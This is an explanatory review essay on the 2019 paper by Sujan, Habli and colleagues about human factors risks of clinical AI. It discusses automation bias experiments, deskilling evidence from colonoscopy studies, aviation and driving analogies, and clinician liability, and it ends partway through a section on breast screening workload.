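# The 2019 paper by Sujan, Habli and colleagues on human factors and the safety of AI in patient care

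## What the 2019 paper argued

Hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence to read scans, recognise dangerous infections and predict which patients are likely to die. Whether this is safe depends on both the software and the people who work with it. Human factors, also called ergonomics, is the study of how people interact with tools, tasks, colleagues and organisations, and its practitioners use it to design safe and effective work. In November 2019, Sujan, Furniss and colleagues applied it to medical AI in *Human factors challenges for the safe use of artificial intelligence*. They argued that accuracy tests alone cannot show whether an algorithm is safe in patient care, because new risks arise when clinicians and AI work together.

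The paper is short, with 29 references and no new data. BMJ Health & Care Informatics published it as a "communication" after external peer review. Funding came from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, which the University of York runs with the Lloyd's Register Foundation to support work on the safety of autonomous systems.

Mark Sujan, the lead author, is a chartered ergonomist who in 2019 worked at Warwick Medical School and at Human Reliability Associates, a consultancy. He later became Professor of Safety Science at York, according to the page *Mark Sujan* from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, where he also teaches. Ibrahim Habli, eighth of the nine authors, is a computer scientist at York. The others include three intensive care clinicians from Derby and a member of NHS Digital's clinical safety team. Unusually, two patients, Kath and Howard Grundy, wrote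 the first draft. They were patient representatives on a related project about infusion pumps, which deliver a drug into a vein at a set rate. Sujan wrote the later drafts. He and Dominic Furniss worked for the consultancy, which sells human factors expertise, so the paper's call for more human factors research comes partly from people who work in that business.

### From the algorithm to the clinical system

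The paper begins with weaknesses in the evidence for medical AI. Most studies compare an algorithm with clinicians on one narrow task, such as telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, and the algorithm often does better. Sujan and colleagues did not dispute those results, but they objected that developers run most of the tests themselves, samples are often small, and few studies follow patients forward in time while clinicians use the tool.

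Sujan and colleagues give as an example of an outside check an audit of 23 symptom checkers, websites and apps that take people's symptoms and offer a likely diagnosis or advice on where to seek care. I.M. Matters (2015), a newsletter for internists, reported that across 45 standard written cases, the tools listed the correct diagnosis first 34% of the time and in their top 20 suggestions 58% of the time.

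The audit gives the argument only limited support. Sujan and colleagues cite it to show that independent checks do not always reproduce developers' headline figures, but they give no developer's figure to compare with the 34%. The audit also tested only the software, because a researcher rather than a patient typed in every case, as *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* (2026) points out. Evidence on whether the tools have since improved is mixed. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) ran 22 apps through the same 45 cases in 2020 and looked at their advice on urgency. Median accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 59.1% five years before, and the apps missed more than 40% of emergencies. However, an average across two dozen apps is a poor guide to any one of them, and in 2025 *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical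 triage-related adverse events* reported 91% accuracy for a single symptom checker on real cases in which the original triage had gone wrong.

Sujan and colleagues expected that AI would seldom deliver a service by itself and would far more often work alongside clinical teams. They therefore wanted evaluators to study the whole clinical system, meaning the people, equipment, procedures and AI that together deliver a service to patients. They gave no source for their forecast, and symptom checkers, which patients often use with no clinician present, are an exception. The forecast is easier to accept for hospital care, where somebody still has to order the scan, look at the result and decide on treatment.

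Researchers studying factories and flight decks argued much earlier that automation changes what people do instead of just replacing them. Putting a clinician next to the algorithm therefore does more than add a safeguard. The classic account is Bainbridge's five-page *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that a designer who tries to eliminate the human operator still leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, along with the job of watching the machine.

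People are bad at monitoring automated systems, for reasons Bainbridge set out. After about half an hour, even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Skills fade without practice, so a former expert who takes over from the machine may by then be a novice. The takeover also comes when something has gone wrong and the work requires more skill than usual. The operator also lacks the up-to-date understanding of the process that hands-on control provides. In manually controlled plants, operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to develop that understanding. And if a computer does the job because it makes better decisions than a person, the person monitoring it has no sound basis for choosing which decisions to overrule.

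A supervising clinician is therefore a safeguard of uncertain quality, and the algorithm's accuracy does not measure that quality. This part of the conclusion seems hard to dispute, because what reaches the patient is usually what a clinician does with the output, so evidence about the output alone is incomplete. Sujan and colleagues did not claim that clinicians are less safe with AI than without it, and their argument does not imply this. It gives a reason to look for new risks, but the size of those risks still has to be measured.

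### Five challenges

Sujan, Habli and colleagues sort the risks under five headings. One is automation bias, which is over-reliance on an automated system. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss something because the system failed to flag it, and to errors of commission, when they follow its wrong advice. For this risk, the authors could cite experiments in which wrong advice made clinicians perform worse.

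Under the heading on human performance, the authors discuss deskilling, in which people lose a skill because a machine does the task and they stop practising it. They add a complication that Bainbridge did not have to consider. Many algorithms learn from clinicians' readings of images, so if clinicians lose their skill, the data for training and checking later algorithms may also get worse.

Handover is the transfer of responsibility for a patient or task. Handover between clinicians is already a known weak point, and AI adds handover from machine to clinician. Designers have to decide when a device should hand over to a clinician and what information it should provide. Ambulance and hospital staff use fixed formats to brief each other, and the authors ask whether handover from an AI system needs an equivalent.

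Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. To maintain it, clinicians need enough information from an AI system during normal operation. The system also depends on what people record, because it cannot take account of a drug that nobody entered. The last heading is contact with patients. AI might free staff to spend more time with patients, or a hospital might use it to run a unit with fewer nurses, in which case a patient who feels a needle come loose may have nobody to tell.

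The list omits some topics that readers now associate with this literature. It has no heading for workload, the demands that tasks place on a person, including the work of supervising an AI system. (Workload does have a heading in a later set of principles, summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Eight human factors and ergonomics principles for healthcare artificial intelligence* (2022).) The list also has no heading for human–AI teaming, which means arranging work so that people and an AI system share information and coordinate their actions, although the authors expect some autonomous devices to operate as part of the clinical team. The paper contains little practical advice. The authors ask eleven questions and leave them open, and their only general recommendation is that human factors research and rigorous evaluation should accompany the development of AI from the start.

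The list also leans towards how people go wrong. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, criticises the discipline as a whole for tending to treat variability in how people work as a liability, when few of its usual remedies would work without that variability. The criticism partly fits the 2019 paper, where the patient who notices the loose needle is one of the few people to catch a problem before the machine does. The authors seem to have noticed this gap themselves. *Human Factors of Using Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (2020), a conference paper by Sujan, Furniss and colleagues, including Habli, has a separate heading for clinicians' ability to adapt.

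### The evidence from aircraft and cars

Much of the 2019 paper's evidence comes from transport, and its two most detailed examples need correcting.

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 flying from Taipei to Los Angeles lost power in one of its four engines at 41,000 feet. It rolled over and fell to 9,500 feet before the captain stabilized it. Two of the 274 people on board suffered serious injuries. In the 2019 paper's account, the autopilot compensated for the engine failure without alerting the pilots, who noticed the failure only when they disengaged the autopilot.

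The US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) gives a different account. According to the board, the flight engineer saw that the engine was not responding, told the captain that it had flamed out, and tried to restart it on the captain's orders, all before the captain disconnected the autopilot. The board described him as "totally cognizant of the engine situation".

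The captain did not know how much the autopilot was correcting. With an outboard engine dead, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. The autopilot had no control over the rudder, so it held the wings level with only the ailerons and spoilers, and turned the control wheel further to the left as the aircraft slowed. The captain did not have his hands on the wheel, and his attention had narrowed to the airspeed indicator. His training had recommended disconnecting the autopilot at the start, but he disconnected it about three minutes and forty seconds after the engine trouble began to affect the aircraft. By then the autopilot could no longer hold the wings level, and the aircraft had rolled more than 45 degrees.

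This is still a case of over-reliance on the autopilot, which the board listed as a contributing factor, as the 2019 paper correctly quotes. But the lesson is different, because the crew already knew about the engine and a louder engine alarm would not have helped. They needed to see that the automation was close to its limit. Two years before the accident, Bainbridge had described how automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by working against it, so that nobody sees the trend until it is beyond control.

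The second example is a study by Burnett, Large and Salanitri (2019), *How will drivers interact with vehicles of the future?*, in which 49 experienced drivers made a simulated thirty-minute commute on five consecutive days. They sat in an Audi TT inside a curved screen at the University of Nottingham. Sujan, Habli and colleagues report that by the end of the week the drivers were spending about 80% of their time on smartphones or reading, but don't mention that the driving was simulated. The percentage refers to the roughly twenty minutes of each trip when automation was available.

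The paper uses the study to show how fast people come to over-rely on automation, but the figures are weaker evidence of this than they first appear. Drivers looked away from the road for over 80% of the automated period on Friday, but they had already done so for almost 70% of it on Monday. The researchers had asked them to bring whatever they would like to do in such a car. The car was designed to do all the driving on the main road and to alert the driver when it needed help, normally with sixty seconds' warning, so reading a book in it was close to the intended use. Burnett and colleagues themselves urged caution in applying the results to real-life behaviour, since drivers perceive little risk in a simulator.

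Their findings about taking back control are more useful. On the first day the drivers drifted on average about two metres from the centre of the lane within seconds of taking over. On the Thursday the researchers added thick fog and gave ten seconds' notice instead of sixty, and the drivers' trust in the car did not fall afterwards. In that emergency, drivers whose display showed the condition of the car's sensors put a hand on the wheel and first glanced at the road 2.1 seconds sooner. Of the drivers whose display prompted them to check for hazards, 36% looked in both side mirrors, while hardly any of those told only to take control looked in either. Neither display design improved the steering that followed. The 2019 paper does not mention these results, though they bear directly on its case for human factors research during development. The RAC Foundation's *How will drivers and passengers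 interact in future automated vehicles?* (2024) reported that taking back control was still difficult in a later Nottingham simulator study of 17 drivers, each with a passenger.

The paper also cites two fatal Tesla crashes, which killed Josh Brown in 2016 and Jeremy Banner in March 2019, as proof that drivers do not always take over from the autopilot when they need to. The crashes show that this happens, but not how often. In 2020 Sujan and colleagues added better evidence from other researchers that a driver may need up to eight seconds to take back full control. In that time a car on a motorway can travel more than 200 metres. They also described a simulator experiment with 16 airline pilots that complicates Bainbridge's account of fading skills. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument scanning were mostly intact even when they seldom practised, but they had more trouble with the mental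 side of manual flight, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. If that result carries over to medicine, it is not reassuring, because AI so often takes over mental work from clinicians.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

Sujan and colleagues concede that clinical systems are "not necessarily comparable" to aircraft or autonomous vehicles, but they do not say which differences matter.

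Time to react is probably the largest difference between driving and clinical care. Bainbridge had already argued that a person can work out what is wrong and step in if a process can run on safely for several minutes, but that only an automatic response will do if it can fail within seconds and without warning. Drivers often have only seconds, while clinicians often have longer. A radiologist can look at a scan again, and blood sugar usually drifts over minutes or hours, although some intensive care drugs act much faster. The eight-second problem therefore matters less in much of medicine, but the China Airlines problem remains. That captain had more than three minutes, which the NTSB considered more than enough, but he could not use them because he did not see the trouble growing. A device that keeps compensating while a patient slowly gets worse could put a nurse in the same position.

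Supervising machines is harder in hospitals than in cockpits or cars because there are more of them. A driver supervises one car, while an intensive care nurse may supervise several infusion pumps on a single patient, each delivering a drug that can alter the response to the others. An alert that works well on one device may be useless when six devices sound together. Bainbridge warned that many flashing red lights confuse operators more than they help them.

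Teamwork also makes handover in clinical care different from handover in a car. A car can hand over only to its driver, whereas a pump might alert the nurse at the bedside or a doctor elsewhere in the building, so designers have to choose whom it alerts. A team also has more people who might catch a mistake, which ought to make clinical care safer than driving alone, but their warnings don't always prevent an accident. The first officer on the China Airlines flight told the captain that the airspeed was falling and that the aircraft was banking to the right, and the captain still lost control.

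The comparison with autopilots holds up best in routine use, where people come to rely on a machine that is usually right and check it less. Much clinical AI is decision support, software that advises a clinician who still makes the decision. The software has no control to hand back, so the danger is that the clinician accepts a wrong answer or misses something the software failed to flag. Autopilots are a weak guide to how often that happens, and finding out requires experiments on clinicians.

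## Experiments on clinicians given wrong advice

Researchers measure automation bias by giving clinicians cases with known answers. The clinicians judge the cases with and without a computer's advice. Some of the advice is wrong, either because the researchers planted errors or because they chose cases that the software gets wrong. In some experiments, each clinician judges the same cases twice, usually weeks apart so that the first answer fades from memory. In others, researchers randomly assign clinicians to receive good or bad advice and compare the groups.

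Planting errors saves time, because a good algorithm makes few mistakes and researchers might otherwise need thousands of cases to see how clinicians respond to them. But the researchers then choose the error rate. If half the advice in an experiment is wrong, the results show how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but not how often they will get it at work.

### The studies behind the 2019 paper

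The 2019 paper relied on three experiments and a review. One experiment followed a UK trial of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Alberdi and colleagues (2004) had 20 readers judge 60 sets of images. Summarising the result in 2020, Sujan and colleagues wrote that the software could make radiologists worse at certain difficult cases that it had classified wrongly.

Another experiment used electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. Most ECG machines print a suggested diagnosis on the recording. Correct suggestions made doctors who were not cardiologists more accurate, while wrong ones lowered their accuracy from 56% to 48%. The experiment involved only 30 trainee doctors and 23 recordings, so the size of that drop is uncertain.

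In the third experiment, on electronic prescribing, decision support reduced errors when it worked correctly, but errors rose by about a third when it failed to warn of a problem or gave wrong advice. The review found only six studies that measured the effect of automation bias on errors. It concluded that over-reliance was more likely when the task was complex or when people had many tasks at once.

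A larger ECG experiment supports the 2019 paper's reading of this evidence. Novotny, Bond and colleagues, in *The Role of Computerized Diagnostic Proposals*, had 30 junior doctors in Brno interpret the same 100 ECGs three times, four weeks apart. In one round each ECG came with a single suggested diagnosis, and half of the suggestions were wrong. The doctors accepted nearly 90% of the correct suggestions. Those training in cardiology also accepted 31% of the wrong ones, and the others accepted 42%, although this difference could be due to chance.

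Wrong advice can also affect treatment without affecting the diagnosis. In *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, trainee doctors read one ECG, some with a wrong computer interpretation attached. Both groups interpreted the ECG similarly, but 30% of those who saw the wrong interpretation recommended a procedure to restore blood flow to the heart, compared with 10% of the rest. Because the study used only one ECG, the result may not generalise, but it suggests that experiments that score only the diagnosis can miss part of the harm.

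### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Pathologists often estimate by eye what share of the cells in a tissue sample are cancerous, because some genetic tests are unreliable if the share is too low. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to do this for 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working system that made its own mistakes. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one type of DNA sequencing.

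In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7%, an expert who had been right without the AI ended up wrong when the AI was also wrong. In 29, the AI helped an expert correct a mistake. Even so, the typical error fell with assistance, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when experts had unlimited time and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds.

Time pressure did not make the harmful reversals more frequent, as there were 19 in each condition. The average error in those cases was larger under time pressure (27.8 points, compared with 19.4 without it), but with so few cases and such scattered errors, this difference could easily be chance. The 7% is also uncertain because no group made the estimates twice without AI. People who estimate a percentage by eye may give an answer on the other side of 25% two weeks later even without advice, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals.

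Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians would notice over time that an AI was wrong. They ran two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an imaginary disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

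In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The physicians gave it to 89% of the "high" patients but only 56% of the "low" ones, so they withheld a useful drug from many people. They later rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, and the correct answer was 50 for both groups. Their average rating was 69.5 for the "high" group and a nearly correct 51 for the "low" group, which they had undertreated.

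In the second experiment the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians still rated its effectiveness at 68 for one group and 47 for the other. The AI's labels can explain only the gap between those ratings. People often believe a useless treatment works when most patients get better anyway. The experiment had no group without labels, so it is unclear how much the physicians would have overrated the drug without them.

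Vinas and colleagues acknowledge a more charitable reading, in which the physicians were sensible to defer to the label at the start. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, and their training teaches them to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen 60 outcomes.

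Language models complicate this because they give wrong answers in fluent, plausible prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

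Physicians offered only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). This is good evidence that the quality of the advice matters even when doctors are free to ignore it. However, both groups had AI advice, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

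### Working out whether an aid helps

The measured rate of automation bias depends on which decisions researchers count. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer questions alone and then again after seeing a language model's answer and its sources. In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. The physician gave up the right answer in 17 of these, which is 2% of all decisions but 35% of those in which this error was possible. Rosbach and colleagues' 7% is a share of all decisions, so it understates how often experts give up a right answer when the AI is wrong.

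The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, so an aid can cause new errors and still do more good than harm. Whether it does depends on how often the aid is right, how much correct advice helps and how much wrong advice hurts.

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that correct advice raises clinicians' accuracy by 6 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 8. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, it helps on average when

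6*p* > 8(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 8/14, or about 57%.

An aid that is right 70% of the time passes this test and raises clinicians' accuracy by 1.8 points on average. If clinicians were busier, or the screen made wrong answers look more convincing, wrong advice might lower accuracy by 20 points instead of 8. The aid would then have to be right in more than 77% of cases to improve accuracy, so at 70% it would lower clinicians' accuracy by 1.8 points on average.

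Testing the algorithm alone gives an estimate of *p* but not of the other two numbers, which depend on the clinicians, the display and the working conditions. The arithmetic illustrates the 2019 paper's argument. The formula also favours the aid in one respect, because it treats all errors as equal, although missing a cancer is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test.

### When the AI is better than the doctor

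The formula also supports a strong objection to worrying about automation bias. Relying on an AI that is right nearly all the time may be the best thing a clinician can do. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. Only 12 readings, or 0.2%, met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. If an AI were that accurate and its correct advice still added 6 points, wrong advice could not cancel the gain even if it misled every clinician every time.

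In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, it reported 80% for the AI and 47% for the physicians.

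Physicians working with a strong AI do not reliably do better than the AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial in which physicians with GPT-4 did better on patient-care tasks than physicians without it, but did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone. In another trial, published in 2026, physicians benefited from seeing the AI's opinion either before or after forming their own, but again did not automatically outperform the AI.

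Clinicians can also make mistakes by distrusting correct advice. In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, the physician was wrong and the model right in 171 decisions, and in 61 of them the physician failed to adopt the correct answer. By comparison, over-reliance on the model led to the loss of 17 right answers. Using these experiments to argue for keeping AI away from clinicians would require a reason why the 17 matter more than the 61.

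Microsoft's comparison, however, does not show whether such a system is safe in use, because it tested the AI against physicians and did not test what physicians do with the AI's answers. By Microsoft's figures, the system was wrong in 17% of the hard cases, but we don't know which of those errors a doctor would have caught or how much harm the rest would have done. The simulated cases also provided findings to whoever asked for them, whereas on a ward somebody has to examine the patient, notice that the drug chart is out of date and act on the result. Microsoft's figures are a good reason to want such a system in a hospital, but its effects there need to be tested with the people who would use it.

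### The dispute over "over-reliance"

The word "over-reliance" implies that the right amount of reliance is known. Several human factors researchers object to it and to the related term "complacency". Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) argued that such labels explain little because they rename the behaviour that needs explaining. For example, a pilot's failure to watch the instruments is attributed to complacency, but the evidence of complacency is that same failure. Stanton and colleagues (2019) objected that this kind of explanation blames the individual and draws attention away from the design of the system. By contrast, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) defended the discipline's concepts as definable and measurable.

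The critics make a sound point about accident reports. The investigators of the China Airlines dive already knew how the flight had gone when they cited the captain's over-reliance on the autopilot. Experiments avoid this circularity because the researchers fix the right answer in advance and then count how often clinicians abandon it. Automation bias in that sense is measurable, and Parasuraman and his colleagues have the stronger argument on that point.

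Counting reversals does not explain why they happen, though. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention, and noted that people skip independent checks most when they are mentally overloaded. That fits the older review's finding about task load and Rosbach and colleagues' finding that experts gave the AI more weight when they had only ten seconds. This explanation suggests addressing clinicians' workload more than their character, which is close to what the critics wanted. The physicians who followed a meaningless label about an unknown disease may instead have trusted a source they had no initial reason to doubt.

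### Remedies

Having an AI explain its predictions, so that clinicians could spot bad reasoning, did not clearly help in an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7%, as AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reported. When the biased predictions came with explanations, accuracy was 63.9%, a difference small enough to be chance.

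In Chanda and colleagues' experiment, when the model was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions if they thought none of the cited sources supported the model. If they thought at least one source did, they kept it in only 8 of 23. The researchers did not assign good and bad sources at random, so part of this gap may exist because physicians who already found the wrong answer persuasive were more likely to think the sources supported it. Still, a citation that looks relevant is clearly not enough to protect a reader from a wrong answer.

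There is little evidence on whether training helps. The physicians in the Pakistan trial had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed suggestions still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat. Specific warnings look more promising. In a series of three experiments on computer-aided search for cancers in mammograms, a mild message about the software's fallibility had no effect, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance.

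Changing what the screen shows might work better than either. In the last round of Novotny and colleagues' experiment, each ECG came with four suggested diagnoses instead of one, and the doctors were more accurate than with no suggestions. The researchers think that people compare the options when given several, but become anchored to one given alone. However, one of the four suggestions was always correct, which made the task a multiple-choice test, and no real machine can guarantee a correct option. All the doctors also did this round last, after seeing the same ECGs twice.

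Sujan and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the evidence for such remedies was "far from clear". Later experiments have mostly added reasons to doubt explanations, and they have not yet produced a design that reliably helps clinicians reject wrong advice while still accepting good advice.

### Responsibility when the check fails

Hospitals and regulators often rely on a clinician's review to make AI safe. This assumes that people review effectively and consistently, but AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that they do not always do so. If design and workload make the clinician's review unreliable, it is hard to justify holding the clinician solely responsible when that review fails.

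The Shared CAIRE (Shared Care AI Role Evaluation) project, with Habli as safety lead, examined this problem. The researchers studied how six AI decision-support tools affected clinicians, drawing on the views of clinicians and patients. Some tools only provided information, some recommended a course of action and some dealt directly with patients. A white paper followed in March 2025, according to the University of York's *Perceived 'burden' of AI greatest threat to uptake in healthcare, study shows* (2025). It warns that clinicians may become "liability sinks", who bear all the legal responsibility for a decision even when a flawed AI system was a major cause of the harm.

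The white paper makes seven recommendations. One is that AI tools should give clinicians information, such as a risk score, rather than recommendations. Clinicians in the study preferred this, and the legal weight of an AI's recommendation is unclear under current product liability law. The white paper calls for that law to be revised before AI tools make any recommendations. It also recommends that AI companies give clinicians enough training and information to accept responsibility for a tool's use, and says clinicians should not be expected to defer to an AI as they would to a senior colleague.

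Showing clinicians information instead of recommendations may clarify who made the decision, but the experiments give little reason to think it prevents over-reliance. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists saw an estimate with supporting images but no treatment advice, and gave the AI's number almost as much weight as their own. In Vinas and colleagues' study, physicians saw only a label and withheld a useful drug because of it. A clinician who trusted a misleading risk score would still have made the decision, and might be the only one liable for it. Product liability reform would help in that situation too, because it does not depend on clinicians catching the error.

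## Studies of clinical AI in daily use

Studies in routine care can show how six months of using AI software affects a doctor and whether patients end up healthier, which an experiment where a doctor judges 60 cases in one sitting cannot. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get AI-assisted care, so other differences between the groups tend to even out. A before-and-after study compares a clinic's results before and after it starts using the software. This is weaker evidence, because anything else that changed at the same time could explain the difference, but it can detect side effects that a trial within one clinic misses. For example, if working with AI makes doctors worse at working without it, comparing AI days with non-AI days won't reveal the harm, because the same doctors work on both.

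Sujan, Habli and colleagues complained in 2019 that trials in real care were rare. That is no longer true for a few uses of AI. In colonoscopy alone, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*.

The complaint still holds for most products. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) examined every AI device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared or approved by December 2025. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial, and only three to a study of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission to hospital. The search covered one US trial register and PubMed, a database of medical papers, so it may have missed trials registered elsewhere. Even if it missed half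 of the devices with registered trials, about 95% of all the devices would still have none.

### Deskilling

Sujan and colleagues worried that radiographers who see only the images an AI selects for them would lose the expertise they now build by reading the full range of images. Reading an image is almost entirely cognitive, and the skills that declined in the 2014 simulator study of airline pilots were also cognitive.

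The best field evidence comes from colonoscopy, which requires both manual and cognitive skill. The doctor steers a camera through the large bowel while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI helps only with the search, by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues studied four Polish centres that began using such a system in late 2021. From then on, whether the AI was on depended on the date of the examination. In their main analysis, they compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from about three months before it was introduced and three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

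The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Commercial bias is also unlikely to explain it, because several of the researchers had financial ties to Olympus, which made the AI, and those ties would more likely have biased them in its favour.

A more serious problem is that the centres became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres filled the free slots from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors who hurried might have found fewer adenomas regardless of AI, and the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

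Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. It was largest at the two centres that started with the highest detection rates, as one would expect if those rates were partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, told the UK's Science Media Centre that there were several reasons to be cautious about concluding that AI alone caused a deskilling effect. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also includes his comment.

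Even if AI did cause the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors were still doing nearly half their colonoscopies without AI, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, which is presumably easier to reverse than a lost skill.

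A Norwegian trial fits this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

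| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced doctors found more polyps than before, and three found fewer.

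Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after AI use had ended, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. So any loss may be temporary, but the Norwegian trial cannot rule out a modest lasting one. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error includes both a fall to roughly 23% and a rise to about 31%. The inexperienced doctors had been gaining experience for nearly two years on average by the last phase, which could have hidden some loss.

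*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) makes the idea of a temporary loss less certain. Pedersen and colleagues installed AI in half the endoscopy units at one centre and collected data for three years. As in Poland, doctors used AI in some examinations and not in others over the same period, yet Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. Ordinary learning over three years could have offset a loss, so this study does not refute the Polish one, but it suggests that the Polish fall is not an inevitable result of using AI part of the time.

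*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. One study doesn't establish deskilling as an effect of medical AI, but it is enough to justify hospitals measuring how well their doctors work when the software is off.

The Polish figures also give some reason to question the trials that favour AI. Before AI was introduced, doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, the same doctors found them in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so AI appeared to help only when compared with their later unaided work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that other trials may also have overstated AI's benefit by comparing it with unaided work that exposure to AI had already made worse.

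A large American study avoids this problem by comparing whole facilities. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes its analysis of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system. The researchers compared 42 randomly selected facilities that had received AI devices with 97 control facilities. Exposure to the devices should not have affected doctors at the control facilities. AI still raised detection significantly, whatever the doctor's skill. The benefit therefore seems real, at least in that system, although the Norwegian trial found none among experienced doctors using the same brand of device.

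None of these studies tests the 2019 paper's feedback loop between lost skill and worse training data. The loop would operate only if clinicians' unaided readings got worse, developers trained on those readings, and nobody corrected the labels against a more reliable standard such as a biopsy. A biopsy can reveal a misjudged polyp but not an overlooked one, so the risk would be greatest for missed findings.

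### Workload

The clearest figures on work saved come from breast screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this method or to one where software first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

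Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported that, in a trial, screen-reading work fell by 44% and the AI group had 29% more cancers detected at screening. Detecting more cancers is not always beneficial, because screening also finds some tumours that would never have caused harm. The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* by Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, therefore concern interval cancers. These appear between a normal screening result and the next appointment, so they include cancers that the screening missed.

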